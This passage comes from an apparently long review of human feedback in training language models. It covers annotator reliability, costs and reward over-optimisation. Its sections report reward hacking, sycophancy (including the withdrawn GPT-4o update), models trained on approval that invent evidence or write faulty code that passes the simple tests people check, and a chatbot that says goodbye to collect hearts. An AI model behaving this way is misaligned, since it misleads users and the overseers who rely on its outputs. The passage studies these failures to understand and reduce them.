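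Hosking and colleagues knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their own marks are not strictly unbiased. The annotators were probably not inattentive, because in the first experiment they gave off-topic responses lower overall ratings more than 97% of the time. Readers tend to trust flat statements such as "The whole cycle takes about 14 days." The researchers suggest using trained annotators who have an incentive to be careful.

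### Consistency in written feedback

Agreement between comments is harder to define. If one person criticises the 14 days and another criticises the repetition, their comments differ but both are right. Researchers have instead studied whether comments make other judgments more consistent.

For *Align Anything*, Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2024) collected preferences for tasks involving text, images, audio and video. They added written critiques and suggestions for improvement because annotators often disagreed about which response was better. To measure the effect of this feedback, they had ten annotators compare 100 pairs of responses for each type of task.

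| Task | Agreement without written feedback | Agreement with it |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers to text prompts | 73.2% | 74.1% |
| Text answers about images | 62.5% | 70.5% |
| Text answers about audio | 61.8% | 68.6% |
| Generating video from text | 60.8% | 65.8% |
| Generating audio from text | 58.7% | 64.3% |

The gain for text alone is within the margin of error, so it is weak evidence for collecting comments on ordinary chatbot answers. Written feedback helped more where annotators had initially agreed less. Writing comments may have made them apply the criteria more carefully, in which case extra time or a checklist might have worked as well.

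Wang and colleagues report that early in the HelpSteer3 project, editors often made the changes they themselves thought were needed instead of following other people's comments. These edits shortened responses by 122 characters on average, while edits that followed the comments lengthened them by 33. The researchers suspect that editors preferred deleting text because it is less work than writing it. An edited response may therefore reflect what was easy for the editor as well as what the commenter thought.

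### Comments from ordinary conversations

Chatbot users also comment on responses unprompted. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the users' later messages. *WildReward* (2026) reports it in only about 18% of 10,000 follow-up messages, nearly all of it negative. Much of the gap is probably due to different definitions, since Liu and colleagues also counted rephrased questions and requests for missing information as feedback. By comparison, users of Meta's chatbot give a heart to only one message in a thousand.

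These comments are hard to use. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini look for feedback in whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained any, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Some of the feedback also favors the wrong behavior. Some users praised models for going along with harmful requests, and *WildReward* describes users who complained about correct refusals.

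Other comments are reasonable but personal. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. The first recipe was not a bad answer for everyone else. They used a model to classify which complaints should apply to anyone who asks the same question, and only 47.9% did. A person who reviewed 165 of these classifications agreed with 86% of them.

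The two teams disagree about how useful the remaining comments are. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write one new answer from scratch and another based on the old answer and the user's complaint. In one of their two datasets, a reward model preferred the answer based on the complaint only 19% of the time, or 48% when its input also included the complaint.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute the problem to the judge. They had a model insert errors into good answers, for example by reversing a condition in a program, and write feedback on each error. They then measured how often the same model and a smaller one fixed the errors with and without the feedback. They repeated the test with real users' complaints.

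| | Larger model, without and with feedback | Smaller model, without and with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 86% → 96% | 43% → 78% |
| Real complaints | 70% → 89% | 26% → 53% |

Among real complaints where only the answer written with feedback fixed the problem, a strong model judge preferred that answer 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. The low win rates in the earlier work may therefore come partly from judges overlooking the correction.

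The evidence is firmer for planted errors than for real complaints, because the model that classified each problem as fixed or not agreed well with human checks on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on real complaints (0.24). Real users' comments can contain useful corrections, but a developer has to find the comments, remove the personal and misguided ones, and recognise when a revision has worked.

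### Careless errors and real disagreement

When two annotators disagree, one may have made a mistake, or both may have judged carefully and wanted different things. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) adds two other possible causes, ambiguous text and unclear instructions. Random mistakes are worth averaging away, but systematic differences between people are information a model could learn.

Published agreement figures often hide this distinction. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports a weighted kappa of 0.89, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The researchers calculated it after the filtering described earlier, which kept only the three closest judgments of each pair. Suppose five people compare two answers and give scores of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2 on the project's scale, where negative numbers favour the first answer and positive numbers the second. The three closest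 scores are 1, 2 and 2, so the filtered record shows unanimous support for the second answer, even though two of the five people preferred the first.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the unfiltered judgments in two datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, the second of which had four people compare each pair. Agreement, measured with the same version of kappa, was 0.39 for HelpSteer2 and 0.27 for MultiPref. In 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of the MultiPref pairs, annotators preferred different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference.

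Three of the researchers then examined 50 of these pairs from each dataset and recorded the likely causes, sometimes several for one pair.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable meaning | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

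Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement between annotators reflects individual taste rather than mistakes. However, their method favours this conclusion because they inferred the causes from the responses, which show differences such as length but not whether an annotator was paying attention.

Asking the same person again is a better test for carelessness. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had scored nearly identical items more than once on 100-point scales. The scores differed by at least 15 points for 20% of such pairs in PRISM, a set of chatbot conversations, and for 36% in PluriHarms, a set of prompts rated for harmfulness. One annotator gave a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 100 to one wording of a request for help overriding a nuclear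 reactor's safety systems and 0 to a different wording.

In 44 cases in PRISM, people gave inconsistent scores to the same prompt and response. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of these, as with the greeting, the person had no real opinion. They classified 14 as opinions formed on the spot. For example, one annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as either balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like misreadings, and one looked like a real but unsettled view.

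The researchers assigned these categories largely from the content of the exchange, so they can't reliably tell a careless annotator from one with no opinion. Either might rate the same greeting 10 one day and 100 the next. But they report that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with the wording and type of content, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. This evidence still doesn't show whether a particular annotator was careless.

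Annotators' inconsistency affected the overall ratings. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts aren't necessarily better. Someone who scores every worrying prompt near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may keep severe annotators as well as careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

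Asking people to judge even a small share of the items twice would help a developer decide how to handle disagreement. People who contradict themselves are adding noise. People who are consistent but disagree with each other may want different things, in which case pooling their verdicts causes the problems with hidden context described earlier. Or they may understand the question differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and another taking it to mean supportive. Retesting can't distinguish these two cases, but a short written reason often could.

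### Time and money per label

Estimates of how much feedback costs and how long it takes vary widely because they cover different tasks. Bansal and colleagues report paying about $1,000 for 6,000 labels at $18 an hour, which implies about 17 cents and 33 seconds per label, with ratings and comparisons counted together. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), annotators took a median of 82 seconds to assess feedback on a story and, if they chose, add their own comments. The table lists these figures alongside those from projects described earlier.

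| Source | Work that the figure covers | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Choosing between two clips of one or two seconds | 3–5 seconds | 0.7 cents (estimate) |
| Bansal and colleagues | Rating one short response or comparing two | 33 seconds (implied) | 17 cents |
| *Help Me Write a Story* | Assessing feedback on a story, with an optional short comment | 82 seconds | – |
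| Wu and colleagues | Comparing four answers or marking up one | 6 minutes | – |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Choosing between two long responses | 7.0 minutes | – |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Choosing and also marking passages in both | 7.6 minutes | – |
| Chen and colleagues | Explaining the faults in a program and repairing it | 27 minutes | $23 |

Only the two rows from CH-Wang and colleagues isolate the time that extra detail adds, which was small for such long texts. Marks or comments would add proportionally much more time for a short response that takes seconds to read. The added time also depends on the length of the comment. Comments in the story task averaged 57 characters, about ten words, while those in HelpSteer3 averaged 438 characters and sometimes required the annotator to check facts online.

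Model judges are far cheaper than human annotators. Bansal and colleagues paid about 0.6 cents for each GPT-3.5 rating and 1.3 cents for each comparison. Comparisons cost more partly because they asked about every pair in both orders.

The price of a single label also leaves out how many labels a developer needs. If one rating has reliability ρ, a standard formula from test theory gives the reliability of the average of *k* independent ratings:

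$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

We can use the alphas from the translation experiment as rough values of ρ. With the alpha of 0.23 for all students' unadjusted ratings, reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take 14 ratings per translation. With the alpha of 0.51 for the eight most consistent students after adjustment, it would take four. A developer could therefore pay consistent annotators about three times as much per rating and still save money. The formula assumes that errors are independent, however, and averaging either group's ratings would not correct a mistake that most annotators share, such as trusting a confident tone.

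## What happens when a model is trained hard against each signal

A reward model that makes some mistakes can still sort ordinary answers fairly well. Those mistakes matter more in training, because the policy shifts towards the answers that score highest, including those the reward model overrates. If annotators liked long answers slightly too much, a policy trained on their verdicts for long enough may pad every answer. *Over-optimisation* means training against a stand-in for human judgment until the score rises while true quality falls. Researchers call behaviour that earns an undeserved score *reward hacking*.

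An answer can score higher than it deserves because the reward model is wrong about what people would prefer, or because people prefer a worse answer.

### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human judges, because the experiment would have required a huge number of human judgments. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this "gold" model and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimised a policy against a small reward model and scored the results with the gold model.

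They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest score. They measured how far the policy had moved by *d*, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score, counted from its starting value, followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

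The constant *a* sets how steeply quality rises at first, and *b* sets how strong the decline is. Each method has its own values of *a* and *b*.

For best-of-*n* sampling, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.25, keeping the best of 16 responses improves the gold score by 0.90, and keeping the best of about 150 improves it by 1.00, the maximum. Keeping the best of 10,000 improves it by only 0.81, although the small reward model rates the chosen response higher still. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-*n* formula from data for up to 1,000 responses and then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

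Part of the shortfall comes from random noise in the scores. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and noise, both normally distributed with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better in true quality, and noise accounts for the other point. This kind of noise makes gains smaller than they look, but it can't make quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model trained on responses where longer was always better may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

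Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. The KL penalty was no more useful than stopping the training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Methods that train directly on comparisons, without a reward model, also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve fits these methods too, and that correcting for length didn't prevent the decline.

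The formula also suggests why developers collect new judgments during training. If they use *k* reward models in turn, each for an equal share of the distance *d*, and each works as well as the first, the final score is *b* *d* log *k* higher than with one model. Suppose *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.4. With one reward model, the score peaks at 1.8 when *d* is 4.5 and falls to 0.8 when *d* is 10. With four, each used for a distance of 2.5, it reaches 6.3. Gao and colleagues derived this benefit from the formula without testing it, and they expect the formula to fail for very short distances.

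These experiments treat the gold model as right by definition. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, they therefore leave out over-optimisation that occurs because people's labels don't match what they really want.

### Verdicts that reward agreement

Sycophancy is the best-studied example of such a mismatch. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its origin in Anthropic's published helpfulness comparisons. They used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of responses by 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model predicted the annotators' choices from these features with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

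Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. But truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

The researchers then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. For each prompt, they generated 4,096 replies that agreed with the user and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model that Anthropic used for Claude 2 preferred this sycophantic reply to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake to the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably when the misconception was hard. This selection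 made the sycophantic replies unusually persuasive, so the figures show what hard optimisation could exploit rather than what happens in an ordinary conversation.

Optimising against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to change its opinion of a text to match theirs. But when Sharma and colleagues used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from another model, the chosen responses repeated users' mistakes less often. Claude 2 was somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so its earlier training must have contributed.

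Counting every agreeable answer as a fault would exaggerate the problem, because users are often right. In October 2026, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta re-examined the question in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using a model judge that considered whether the user's claim was valid. They applied it to three sets of human comparisons: Anthropic's, Chatbot Arena's (a website where users compare two models' answers), and Community Alignment, whose annotators are in five countries. The last two columns show how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one.

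| Dataset | Both equally agreeable | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 39.6% | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 51.8% | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 69.8% | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The preference for agreement was weak overall and often largest where agreement was appropriate. But Chatbot Arena's users favoured agreement when someone was wrong about a moral or personal matter, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly disfavoured it. So whether comparisons reward sycophancy depends on who makes them and what the developer asks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on the comparisons, so their figures don't show how much hard training would amplify a small preference.

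### Thumbs and hearts in public chatbots

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably added to the increase in sycophancy, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake, and it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

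The checks before release failed partly because they relied on the same kind of signal. A small group of users seemed to like the new version, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the user data. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

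Meta's experiment with heart reactions is easier to interpret, because the three versions of its chatbot differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, since people often close a conversation with one. The word appeared in 0.72% of the chatbot's responses without the heart reward, 2.0% at the lower weight and 2.8% at the higher one.

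At the higher weight, the chatbot sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions, and their helpfulness scores fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher.

Real hearts increased after this training, so the reward model wasn't badly wrong about what users would react to. Most of the problem came from treating a heart as a sign of a good answer. Collecting more hearts would not have helped. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high.

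### Convincing people of wrong answers

False answers with convincing arguments are harder to catch than flattery, which is fairly easy to notice once someone looks for it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval produces more such answers.

In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO against a reward model trained either on judgments of such arguments or on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. In the other task, the model wrote programs and received a reward if they passed the two easiest tests. This reward imitated human evaluators, who tended to try only a few simple cases. People then judged the model's output on 250 questions per task, with three minutes for each answer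 and ten for each program, and earned more money for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. The trained models invented or selectively quoted evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the tests people thought of.

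A later check of the code casts doubt on how much of this would happen in ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the training program cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, so in about 87% of cases the model lacked the information needed to determine the right answer. The reward model didn't receive the passage at all, so it could only reward arguments that sounded plausible. The
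 program also cut short about a third of the programming prompts.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, using a newer model and giving the full passage to both that model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the programming experiment or the tests with people.

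*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues that truncation is common in training software. They hid the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. That situation is realistic, but the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice and didn't mention this choice. The experiment is good evidence that a model learns to persuade when its judge can't check the facts, but much weaker evidence about training in which the judge can.

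### Gaming the steps

Lightman and colleagues showed that a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, can select good solutions, but they did not train the model that wrote the solutions on those scores. A model trained on step scores can learn to raise them without reasoning any better.

Suppose a solution has three sound steps that score 0.97 each and a false one that scores 0.10. If the reward is the average score, the solution earns 0.75. Adding twelve trivial restatements that score 0.99 each would raise this to 0.93 and leave the mistake in place. Multiplying the scores removes the incentive to pad, but it encourages the policy to leave out any step that might look doubtful. Another option is the reward that Jia and colleagues analysed, the change each step makes to the estimated chance of success, *p*. Over the whole solution, these rewards add up to

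$$(p_1 - p_0) + (p_2 - p_1) + \dots + (p_n - p_{n-1}) = p_n - p_0$$

Padding that leaves the estimate unchanged now earns no reward, and the total reward doesn't depend on how the policy divides its reasoning into steps. But if a reward model supplies the estimates, the policy can still learn to write steps that raise its estimates without being correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as a typical failure of process reward models.

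The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the development of R1, its January 2025 reasoning model, and gave them up. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from its technical report, the company did so partly because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek's researchers also wrote that a model-based process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining the reward model to keep up would have complicated the work. They instead used programs that checked final answers and formatting.

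DeepSeek avoided learned rewards for whole answers as well as for steps in the reasoning stage, for fear of large-scale reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that when a reward model was used for helpfulness, the policy exploited its biases, and performance on complex reasoning tasks could suffer. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey first published in 2024, DeepSeek still added learned rewards in the last stage of training, once the model's reasoning was well established.

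DeepSeek reported failed attempts, not a controlled comparison, so "inevitably" is stronger than the evidence. The 2026 methods described earlier combine step scores with a check of the final answer, either by adding the two or by counting the step scores only if the check succeeds. This limits what a policy can gain from steps that merely look right, but it requires a task with a checkable answer.

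Detailed criteria for a whole answer can also fail by explicitly rewarding the wrong behavior. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading rubrics for 20 desirable values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with each rubric and, for comparison, with a rubric that favoured the opposite of the value. The models trained to show a value agreed inappropriately more often than their counterparts, and the difference grew throughout training, from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 3.0 points after 1,000 (39.9% versus 36.9%). By then it had the same direction for all 20 values. The effect is small, and the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to cause it. With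 randomly chosen values, the models trained to show the value agreed inappropriately more often in some cases and less often in others. A developer who had read the rubric would have had a chance to catch the problem before training, which is harder to do with a set of verdicts.

### Stopping to ask for fresh comments

The most direct test of written feedback under hard training is *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026). It covers tasks that experts can judge well but slowly, so an expert can review only a small share of what the model writes during training. A weaker reward model has to judge the rest.

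Their procedure is a loop:

1. The policy trains against the weak reward model until the expert's opinion of its output stops improving.
2. Training stops, and the expert writes comments on the policy's latest responses.
3. The reward model learns from these comments, and training resumes.

In one task, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for AI alignment research. The reward model was a copy of the model being trained. Larger Claude models acted as the expert, writing a detailed critique of each response and then scoring it out of 100.

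To find out how much improvement was possible, Ye and Benton first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores. This raised the scores by 39 points for stories and 18 points for plans. For stories it took roughly 150,000 expert reviews, far more than people could supply. They report the other results as the share of this gain that a method achieved:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{starting score}}{\text{best achievable score} - \text{starting score}}$$

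The table gives the results for stories.

| What the reward model learned from | Updated during training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's grading instructions only | No | 8% |
| A rubric based on the expert's critiques, added to its prompt | Yes | Up to 35% |
| Scores alone, 20,000 reviews at first | Yes | Over-optimisation within 200 steps of each update |
| Critiques and scores, 3,000 reviews at first | Yes | About 80% |
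| Critiques without scores, 3,000 reviews at first | Yes | About 80% |
| Critiques and scores, 20,000 reviews at first | Yes | 100% |

Recovering 80% of the gain, or about 31 points, took up to 20 times fewer reviews than training on the expert directly, but still about 7,500. At ten minutes each, those reviews would take a person 1,250 hours. Recovering the full gain took a third as many reviews as direct training. For the research plans, it took a tenth as many.

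These successes came from fine-tuning the reward model. Ye and Benton updated these reward models on a fixed schedule, every 250 to 800 steps, because the models stayed reliable enough not to need constant checking. Putting rubrics or graded examples into the prompt worked less well. For stories, the rubrics stopped helping after the first update, and for plans they did no better than the expert's original instructions. However, fine-tuning needs a large first batch of reviews, because training on only a few made the reward model agree less with the expert than before.

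The reward model that learned only from scores received as many reviews as the most successful one. Each update brought it back into agreement with the expert, but within a couple of hundred steps the policy found new ways to exploit it. The comments may not explain the whole difference, because this reward model produced a number directly, whereas the others wrote a critique before giving a score. Ye and Benton didn't test a reward model that wrote critiques but learned only from the expert's scores, so their result doesn't separate the benefit of the comments from that of reasoning before scoring.

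They also tried to predict which reward models would hold up. Reinforcement learning makes a response more probable in proportion to its *advantage*, the amount by which its score exceeds the average for the prompt. To a first approximation, the expert's score should therefore change in proportion to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A_{\text{expert}}(x,y)\; A_{\text{reward model}}(x,y)\big]$$

and rise whenever the two judges' advantages are positively correlated. In practice it sometimes fell while the correlation was still positive. Ye and Benton suggest that sudden failures, such as incoherent or extremely long responses, do more damage than the approximation allows for. A reward model that agrees with people about ordinary responses may therefore still be unsafe to train against.

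The evidence covers only two tasks and two policies, with one or two runs of each method. Results varied noticeably between runs on the same data, though less than between methods. A language model acted as the expert, and human experts would probably write shorter comments and contradict each other more. They might also make systematic mistakes that a good reward model would learn, much as models can follow a wrong comment.

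### Whether detail protects

In Ye and Benton's experiments, neither detailed feedback nor fresh feedback was enough on its own. The reward model trained on scores received fresh feedback and still failed quickly, while rubrics were detailed but soon stopped helping. Ye and Benton also restarted the policy from the beginning with reward models from different rounds of the loop. The first-round reward model had learned from full critiques, but only of the untrained model's stories, and it didn't recover the whole gain. The second- and third-round reward models did. All of them agreed with the expert about equally well on early stories, but the later ones agreed more on stories written after several hundred steps of training. The later ones had also seen more reviews in total, which may explain part of their advantage.

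Experiments by Gao and colleagues show that a developer can also reduce over-optimisation by using a larger reward model or more comparisons, without making the feedback more detailed. Detail is most useful when reviews are scarce, because the reward model then has to learn more from each one.

All of these measures bring the reward model closer to the judgments it is trained on, which doesn't help when those judgments are wrong. If users enjoy flattery, new thumbs-up ratings will reward it, and so will comments that praise a chatbot for being supportive. Ye and Benton measured success with the same expert models that supplied the feedback, so any fault those models failed to detect would have counted as an improvement. Even training directly on the expert models' scores eventually made the outputs lose their variety, and the researchers had to choose manually when to stop training.

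Correcting the judge requires changes other than more detailed feedback. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the input of Claude 2's reward model, it picked less sycophantic responses, with no new feedback collected. OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process after withdrawing its update. Chandna and colleagues reran the training on Wen and colleagues' reading task with a reward model that still gave one number for each answer. Letting the policy and the reward model see the whole passage was enough to raise accuracy from near chance to 72%.

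## Whether detailed feedback produces better models, and whether it must come from people

A fair test of detailed feedback would spend the same amount of money on two kinds of feedback, train the same model on each, and have people compare the results. Published experiments usually keep only the responses the same. Each response might get one verdict and one comment, although the comment took much longer to write. At the speeds reported earlier, a person can give about a hundred verdicts on short responses in an hour, or explain and repair two faulty programs. A comment may therefore improve a model more than a verdict does, but still improve it less per dollar.

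### Verdicts, comments and corrections from the same conversations

Meta ran one of the broadest comparisons of feedback from human annotators. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers ask chatbots with internet search for help with tasks such as choosing gravel for a driveway. The crowdworkers marked each reply as satisfactory or not, and explained in their own words what was wrong with the unsatisfactory ones. They also picked the cause, which could be a poor search query, poor use of the search results or something else. Depending on the cause, they wrote a better query, selected the useful part of the results or wrote a better reply.

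All the feedback came from the same conversations, but the amount of each type differed. The first round of training data had verdicts on 38,523 replies but rewritten versions of only 6,601. Xu and colleagues trained two chatbots of about 3 billion parameters, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, and had crowdworkers talk to the trained versions. The table shows the share of replies that the crowdworkers judged good.

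| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Comments | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Verdicts, used to pick the best of several replies | 36.1% | 53.7% |
| Verdicts, used to steer the choice of each token | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Rewritten replies | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrections to the component at fault | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Corrections to the component at fault, plus verdicts | 47.0% | 59.1% |

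Corrections to the faulty component were the most effective single kind of feedback for both chatbots, which supports the case for locating faults. Adding verdicts improved the results further. The ranking of the other kinds is less clear, because rewritten replies worked better than verdicts for BlenderBot 2 but worse for SeeKeR.

Comments did fairly badly, but the researchers used them crudely. They trained the chatbots to predict the comments, with special tokens to distinguish these from ordinary replies, and acknowledge that other methods might work better. They also didn't compare how long each kind of feedback took to give. Their annotators were paid, and they warn that requests for detailed feedback might put ordinary users off.

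Detailed feedback on one model can at least help train a later one. Meta used the corrections from these small chatbots to help train BlenderBot 3, which has 175 billion parameters. Crowdworkers judged 64.8% of its replies good, compared with 43.0% for a model of the same size that was given only a few examples in its prompt. BlenderBot 3 also learned from other conversations, so the corrections explain only part of the difference.

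### Ratings, preferences and reasons for the same responses

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), from Nvidia, compared three kinds of feedback on the same responses. Annotators rated both responses in each pair on the five HelpSteer attributes, chose the better one, stated how much better it was and explained why. Removing pairs without a clear favourite left 7,118 preferences. The researchers trained reward models on each kind of feedback, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and tested them on RewardBench.

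| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Ratings of all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Preferences without their strength | 91.5 |
| Preferences with their strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences with their strength | 93.7 |
| Preferences alone, predicted as text | 90.0 |
| Written reasons and preferences, predicted as text | 88.1 |

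To account for the strength of each preference, Wang and colleagues multiplied the Bradley–Terry loss by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". With this change, preferences did about as well as ratings, as the remaining gap of 0.3 points is too small to mean much on a test of 2,985 pairs. They conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in it. The two formats also complement each other, since annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

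However, the annotators compared the responses only after rating both, which may have made their preferences more careful than those of people who only compare. The researchers also don't report separate times for the two tasks, so the experiment can't show which task makes better use of annotators' time.

The last two rows of the table show the effect of written reasons. These reward models read both responses and generate a verdict as text. Training them to write the annotators' reasons before the verdict lowered the score by about two points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model can learn why a response is better more effectively from the verdicts than from people's explanations, as supporters of simple verdicts would expect. They caution that the dataset was small and that annotators wrote their reasons without much structure.

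A year later, Nvidia got a better result from comments by turning them into yes-or-no questions. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the human comments in HelpSteer3. A language model extracted principles from each comment, such as "code readability: no", and quoted the words that supported them. The researchers kept a principle only if the other annotators' comments contained a similar one, which reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. Three volunteers checked 126 of the extracted principles, and a majority agreed with 88.9% of them.

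A reward model then learned to answer whether a response satisfied a given principle. Its reward is

$$r = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$$

The new model scored 83.6 on RM-Bench and 76.3 on JudgeBench, two tests of reward models. A Bradley–Terry model trained on preferences between the same responses scored 78.5 and 68.9. Some of this lead comes from the researchers giving the new model a principle suited to each category of question. When they always asked about accuracy instead, its scores fell to 81.9 and 70.9, cutting its lead from 5.1 points to 3.4 on RM-Bench and from 7.4 to 2.0 on JudgeBench.

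The researchers also trained Qwen3-32B with each kind of reward. Its score on Arena Hard v2, a test scored by a model judge, rose from 44.0 to 55.6 with the rewards based on principles and to 47.5 with the Bradley–Terry rewards. The feedback may not explain the whole difference, because the reward model that used principles in this experiment reasoned at length before answering and the Bradley–Terry model didn't.

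The choice of training algorithm can matter more than any of these differences. HelpSteer2-Preference trained the same policy with the same reward model using two algorithms, PPO and the simpler REINFORCE. On the original Arena Hard test, the PPO version scored 58.6 and the REINFORCE version 85.0. Experiments that use a different algorithm for each kind of feedback, as Meta's did, are therefore hard to interpret.

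### Critiques, rewrites and repairs

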